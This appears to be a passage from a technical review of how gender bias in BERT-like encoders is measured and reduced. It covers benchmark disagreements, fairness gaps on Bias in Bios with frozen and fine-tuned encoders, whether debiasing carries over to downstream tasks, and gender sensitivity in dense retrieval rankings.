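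The benchmarks often disagreed. CDA raised BERT's SEAT effect but slightly improved its scores on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Untreated ALBERT scored 59.93 on StereoSet, which suggests clear stereotyping, but 48.09 on CrowS-Pairs, which suggests none. For GPT-2, none of the six SEAT tests showed statistically significant gender bias, but the StereoSet score was 62.65. Small test sets also add noise. On the 105 CrowS-Pairs items about religion, Sent-Debias moved GPT-2's score from 62.86 to 35.24.

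Some bias scores also improved because the model became worse at language. CDA lowered ALBERT's StereoSet bias score from 59.93 to 55.85, but its language modeling score fell from 89.77 to 77.11. Combining the two scores with the ICAT formula gives an overall drop from 71.9 to 68.1.

The choice of training settings can matter as much as the choice of method. When He and colleagues trained MABEL with a learning rate of 0.00001 instead of 0.00005, its ICAT score fell from 73.98 to 68.60, about the same as Sent-Debias's 68.42. They chose the settings that did best on StereoSet, so MABEL's lead on that benchmark is somewhat inflated if they tuned and tested on the same items.

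*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) raises a more basic objection, that StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias fail to spell out their assumptions about what counts as a stereotype. In the StereoSet item "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", both "soft" and "determined" complete a sweeping claim about girls, so a model that makes each claim half the time isn't obviously unbiased. Meade's group add that even a perfect score doesn't show that bias is absent.

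Newer work has not settled on a common measure. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (Hossain, Haque and colleagues, 2025) introduces another score, MALoR, based on the probabilities a model gives to gendered words in sentences about professions. Training on gender-swapped text lowered BERT's score for "he" and "she" from 1.27 to 0.08. This large drop can't be compared with any of the results above, and it is again a change in word probabilities. The paper uses downstream tasks to check that the model still performs well.

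### Two measures of the gap on Bias in Bios

Bias in Bios measures decisions directly. The table shows results after fine-tuning, with both gaps in percentage points. Li and colleagues ran CCPA themselves, and the other rows come from He and colleagues.

| Encoder | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women | Overall gap | Root-mean-square gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.69% | 83.50% | 1.189 | 14.4 |
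| Sent-Debias | 84.10% | 82.92% | 1.180 | 14.4 |
| Context-Debias | 84.08% | 83.18% | 0.931 | 13.7 |
| FairFil | 83.52% | 82.78% | 0.746 | 14.2 |
| MABEL | 84.92% | 84.34% | 0.599 | 13.2 |
| CCPA | 85.41% | 85.95% | 0.544 | 12.1 |

From BERT to CCPA, the overall gap falls by 54% and the root-mean-square gap by only 16%. For FairFil the figures are 37% and about 1%. To see how this can happen, let $p_M(y)$ be the share of men who work in occupation $y$, and $p_F(y)$ the share of women. The overall gap is the size of

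$$\sum_y p_M(y)\,\text{TPR}_{M,y}-\sum_y p_F(y)\,\text{TPR}_{F,y}$$

where $\text{TPR}_{M,y}$ and $\text{TPR}_{F,y}$ are the true-positive rates for men and women in that occupation. Each gender's average gives most weight to the occupations where that gender is common.

Suppose that 90% of the men are surgeons and 10% are nurses, and the reverse for women. A classifier recognizes 80% of the male surgeons and 60% of the female ones, and 80% of the female nurses and 60% of the male ones. It then recognizes 78% of the men and 78% of the women, so the overall gap is zero, even though the gap within each occupation is 20 points. In both occupations, the classifier recognizes fewer of the people whose occupation is unusual for their gender.

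The overall gap can also be large when the classifier treats men and women equally. If it recognizes 90% of nurses and 70% of surgeons, regardless of gender, it recognizes 88% of the women and 72% of the men only because a larger share of the women are nurses.

CCPA reversed the overall gap as well as shrinking it. BERT's accuracies favor men by 1.19 points, while CCPA's favor women by 0.54. The formula in the paper drops the sign, so it doesn't show the reversal.

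The root-mean-square gap also has a weakness, because it counts rare occupations as much as common ones. If the test set includes only 20 women in some occupation and the classifier recognizes 70% of them on average, chance alone gives the measured rate a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Squaring keeps these errors from canceling, so even a perfectly fair classifier would have a gap above zero.

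Differences between training runs make the improvements less certain. Over three runs, FairFil's overall gap had a standard deviation of 0.41 points, almost as large as its 0.44-point improvement over BERT. MABEL's root-mean-square gap was 1.2 points smaller than BERT's, which had a standard deviation of about 1 point.

In their experiments with Co2PT, Dong and colleagues measured a root-mean-square gap of 11.9 points for BERT and 12.6 for MABEL, so MABEL was slightly less fair than the encoder it was meant to improve. CCPA's 12.1 would be no improvement over that BERT score either. Li's group didn't report a BERT run of their own on this task, so we can't tell how much of CCPA's apparent gain comes from the method.

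Methods that use the gender of the people in the training data have done better in some cases. He et al. quote a gap of 11.5 points with 85.04% accuracy for R-LACE, which removes gender information from the encodings by projection. They quote a gap of 16.8 points for a contrastive method that uses gender labels. These figures come from other papers with other set-ups, so small differences between them mean little.

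### Results with a frozen encoder

Fine-tuning changes the encoder, which makes it hard to tell what debiasing contributed. He et al. therefore also froze each encoder and trained only a linear classifier on top. This tests more directly whether a changed encoding leads to fairer decisions.

| Encoder, frozen | Accuracy | Overall gap | Root-mean-square gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.63% | 1.436 | 20.0 |
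| Sent-Debias | 75.55% | 1.452 | 19.5 |
| Context-Debias | 78.27% | 1.595 | 21.4 |
| FairFil | 74.69% | 1.357 | 22.5 |
| INLP | 72.36% | 2.261 | 6.9 |
| MABEL | 80.98% | 1.012 | 15.9 |

FairFil was almost five points less accurate than untreated BERT, and its gap within occupations was larger. This is the clearest evidence that a lower SEAT effect doesn't ensure fairer decisions, although He's version of FairFil lacks the CLUB term.

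With frozen encoders, MABEL reduced the gap by 4.1 points compared with BERT and made the classifier slightly more accurate. When both encoders were fine-tuned, MABEL's gap was only 1.2 points smaller. Fine-tuned BERT had a smaller gap (14.4 points) than frozen MABEL, so someone who can fine-tune the whole encoder may gain more from doing so than from debiasing a frozen one.

INLP has the largest overall gap but the smallest gap within occupations. Anyone who looked only at the overall gap would conclude that INLP made decisions less fair. It does lower accuracy by more than seven points.

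The MABEL paper also reports the frozen test for the version of MABEL that replaces the alignment loss with InfoNCE on swapped pairs. Its root-mean-square gap was 18.0 points, compared with 17.2 for MABEL with the usual alignment loss and 20.0 for BERT. As on Bias-NLI, MABEL's contrastive loss was counteracting the training on swapped pairs.

### Whether debiasing carries over to later tasks

The case for debiasing an encoder in advance is that every program built on it would benefit. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that the reduction in bias can carry over when the encoder is reused. They trained RoBERTa on one labeled task while reducing bias, discarded the classifier, and fine-tuned the encoder on new data without further debiasing. Their tests covered hate speech, toxicity, occupations and coreference.

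In the simplest test, they split a collection of posts labeled for hate speech into two halves, one for each stage. Hate speech classifiers often flag harmless sentences that mention a group, such as "I am a Muslim", so training penalized the classifier for relying on such words. Reliance on a word was measured by how much removing it changed the prediction. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the final classifier wrongly flagged posts that mention a group. For sentences made from templates, it gives the sum of the differences over the groups. The last column is the share of harmless news sentences that the classifier did not flag.

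| Training | Gap on posts | Gap on templates | News sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half only | 35.6 | 21.5 | 68.6% |
| Second half only, reducing bias | 18.7 | 4.8 | 84.1% |
| Both halves | 37.4 | 17.7 | 75.4% |
| Both halves, reducing bias on the first | 34.3 | 10.0 | 81.4% |

Reducing bias in the first stage nearly halved the gap on templates but hardly changed it on real posts. Reducing bias in the final stage worked much better on both. Jin and colleagues expected this. They argue that reducing bias in the first stage is useful when people can't do it in the final stage, for example because they lack data on gender or ethnicity.

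The result from Jin's group supports FairFil and MABEL only indirectly. The group reduced bias in a model's predictions on a labeled task, whereas contrastive methods change encodings without correcting decisions on any task. For gender, the group found the penalty on words ineffective and instead trained the encoder to keep a second network from predicting gender. This training requires gender labels, which swapped pairs are meant to avoid.

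Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, asked whether association scores predict bias in applications. They made older word vectors more or less biased in two ways. They either removed up to 5% of the training text, choosing sentences that fit or contradicted stereotypes, or moved pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper" apart or together after training. They then used the vectors in systems for coreference in English and hate speech detection in English and Spanish.

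Across hundreds of trained models, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared bias scores from WEAT, the single-word forerunner of SEAT, with the systems' differences in precision and recall between groups. A few conditions showed a moderately high correlation. Most showed either no correlation or a negative one, in which word vectors with less measured bias went with more biased systems. They thought it unlikely that more complex encoders would change this, but they did not test any.

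One possible explanation is that the two tests measured different things. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison using words from the application tests. The correlation became moderate to high for WinoBias but was still weak or absent for hate speech. Even where the correlation was high, a bias score of zero for the word vectors corresponded to an F1 difference of about 0.1 between sentences that fit stereotypes and those that go against them.

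*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) describes a similar problem with encoders. Orgad and colleagues had found that compression, which measures how easily a probe can extract gender, correlated strongly with unfair predictions when both were measured on the same texts. When the paper measured the gender information on different texts, the correlation disappeared ($r^2=0.025$, so one measure explained only 2.5% of the variation in the other). This casts doubt on using SEAT to predict unfair decisions, because its sentences, such as "This is he", look nothing like the texts that most programs process.

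Later studies of BERT-like models mostly agree that the link between debiased encodings and fairer decisions is weak. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (*Debiasing Isn't Enough!*, 2022) found that debiased models relearn social biases during fine-tuning. Steed, Panda and colleagues (*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, 2022) found that reducing bias before fine-tuning did little for fairness in two classification tasks, and that bias in the fine-tuning data explained the results better. Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (*How Far Can It Go?*, 2023) concluded that encoder debiasing methods often hide gender information from the tests without removing it. None of the methods they tried made text classifiers consistently fairer by itself.

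Meade and colleagues found that debiasing barely affected how well models did on ordinary language tasks after fine-tuning, and they suggest that fine-tuning restores useful information that debiasing had removed. If so, it could also restore gender information whenever gender helps to predict the labels. Gender does help when a model predicts a person's occupation from their biography, because most nurses are women and most surgeons are men.

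Reducing the gender information in encodings does not necessarily make predictions fairer. *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports this result from a comparison of a range of debiasing methods, including a contrastive one of their own. A classifier can ignore gender information that is present. Orgad's group, for example, balanced their training data and got fairer predictions from encodings that still revealed gender. Removing gender information can also remove details that the classifier needs in order to recognize female surgeons, for example, which lowers their true-positive rate.

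Changes to the encoding may still lead to fairer decisions in some cases. MABEL kept its improvement on WinoBias after fine-tuning on a coreference task, and it also kept its advantage on Bias-NLI after fine-tuning. Both tests change or compare gendered words in otherwise similar sentences, much like MABEL's training data. The biographies, where MABEL's improvement was smallest, differ from one another in many ways besides gendered words.

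### Encoders used for search

A search engine can use encodings without a classifier. In dense retrieval, an encoder turns the query and each document into vectors, and the engine ranks the documents by the dot product of their vectors with the query's. No further model is trained on the encodings, so a change in them directly affects the ranking.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026) studied how gendered words affect these rankings. They used 118 queries that don't mention gender. Each query had one relevant and one irrelevant document, and each document had a male, a female and a neutral version. For the query "career opportunities nurse", the relevant document explains why nursing is a great career choice for men, for women or for "you". They tested five small encoders trained for search, based on BERT, DistilBERT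 and MiniLM.

Many documents got similar scores in all three versions. Where the scores differed, both gendered versions tended to score below the neutral one, and the male version usually scored above the female one. All five encoders showed this pattern.

To find the source of the differences, Chen and colleagues ran an encoder on two versions of a document and copied internal values from the higher-scoring version into the lower-scoring one, one component at a time. If $s_{\text{low}}$ and $s_{\text{high}}$ are the original scores and $s_{\text{patched}}$ is the score after copying, the effect of a component is

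$$\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{low}}}{\sqrt{1+(s_{\text{high}}-s_{\text{low}})^2}}$$

The denominator keeps tiny differences from dominating the average. When copying completely removes a difference, the effect is 0.89 if the difference was 2, but only 0.10 if it was 0.1.

The differences were already present in the input vectors of the gendered words. In most of the encoders, a few attention heads (components that pass information between words) in the last layers carried these differences to the final encoding. Replacing the output of these heads with its average made the scores more equal, but not for some of the documents with the largest differences from the neutral version. In those cases, the neutral word also appeared in the query, as "partner" does in "when is a partner too tall?". The same heads therefore help the encoder match words in the query to words in the document, which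 is essential to search.

Chen's group also tried to correct the scores without retraining. They took the average difference between the internal values for male and female documents and added multiples of it as the encoder ran. Applying this to the input vectors of gendered words made the scores more equal whether the difference was added or subtracted, possibly only because it added noise. Applying it at the attention heads shifted the preference towards women or men, depending on the sign of the multiple, but the group warns that this could also disturb the matching of words.

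Swapped pairs seem well suited to this problem, at least in theory. If $q$ is the encoding of the query and $d_m$ and $d_f$ are the encodings of the male and female versions, the difference in score is

$$|q\cdot d_m-q\cdot d_f|\leq\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d_m-d_f\rVert$$

If training made the encodings of a document and its gender-swapped version identical, both would get the same score for every query. Encodings that are only nearly identical can still get different scores. For vectors of length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.98 between the two encodings allows their scores to differ by up to 0.2, which could be enough to change the order of closely ranked documents.

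Training on swapped pairs would not directly address the tendency to rank both gendered versions below neutral ones, because the pairs contain no neutral versions. Some searches also need gender information. Chen's group give the example of a query about ovarian cancer, for which documents about women should come first. Finally, a filter like FairFil's could harm the ranking itself, because training with a separate critic doesn't require the product of the query's encoding and a relevant document's encoding to stay high.

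Chen's group did not test contrastive debiasing, and the papers on FairFil, MABEL, CCPA, Co2PT and TriCon-Fair don't include a search test. The encoders in the retrieval study are no larger than BERT's base version, while current embedding models can have billions of parameters. It would be useful to train one of these larger models on gender-swapped pairs, then check its scores for all three versions of each document and the quality of its ranking.
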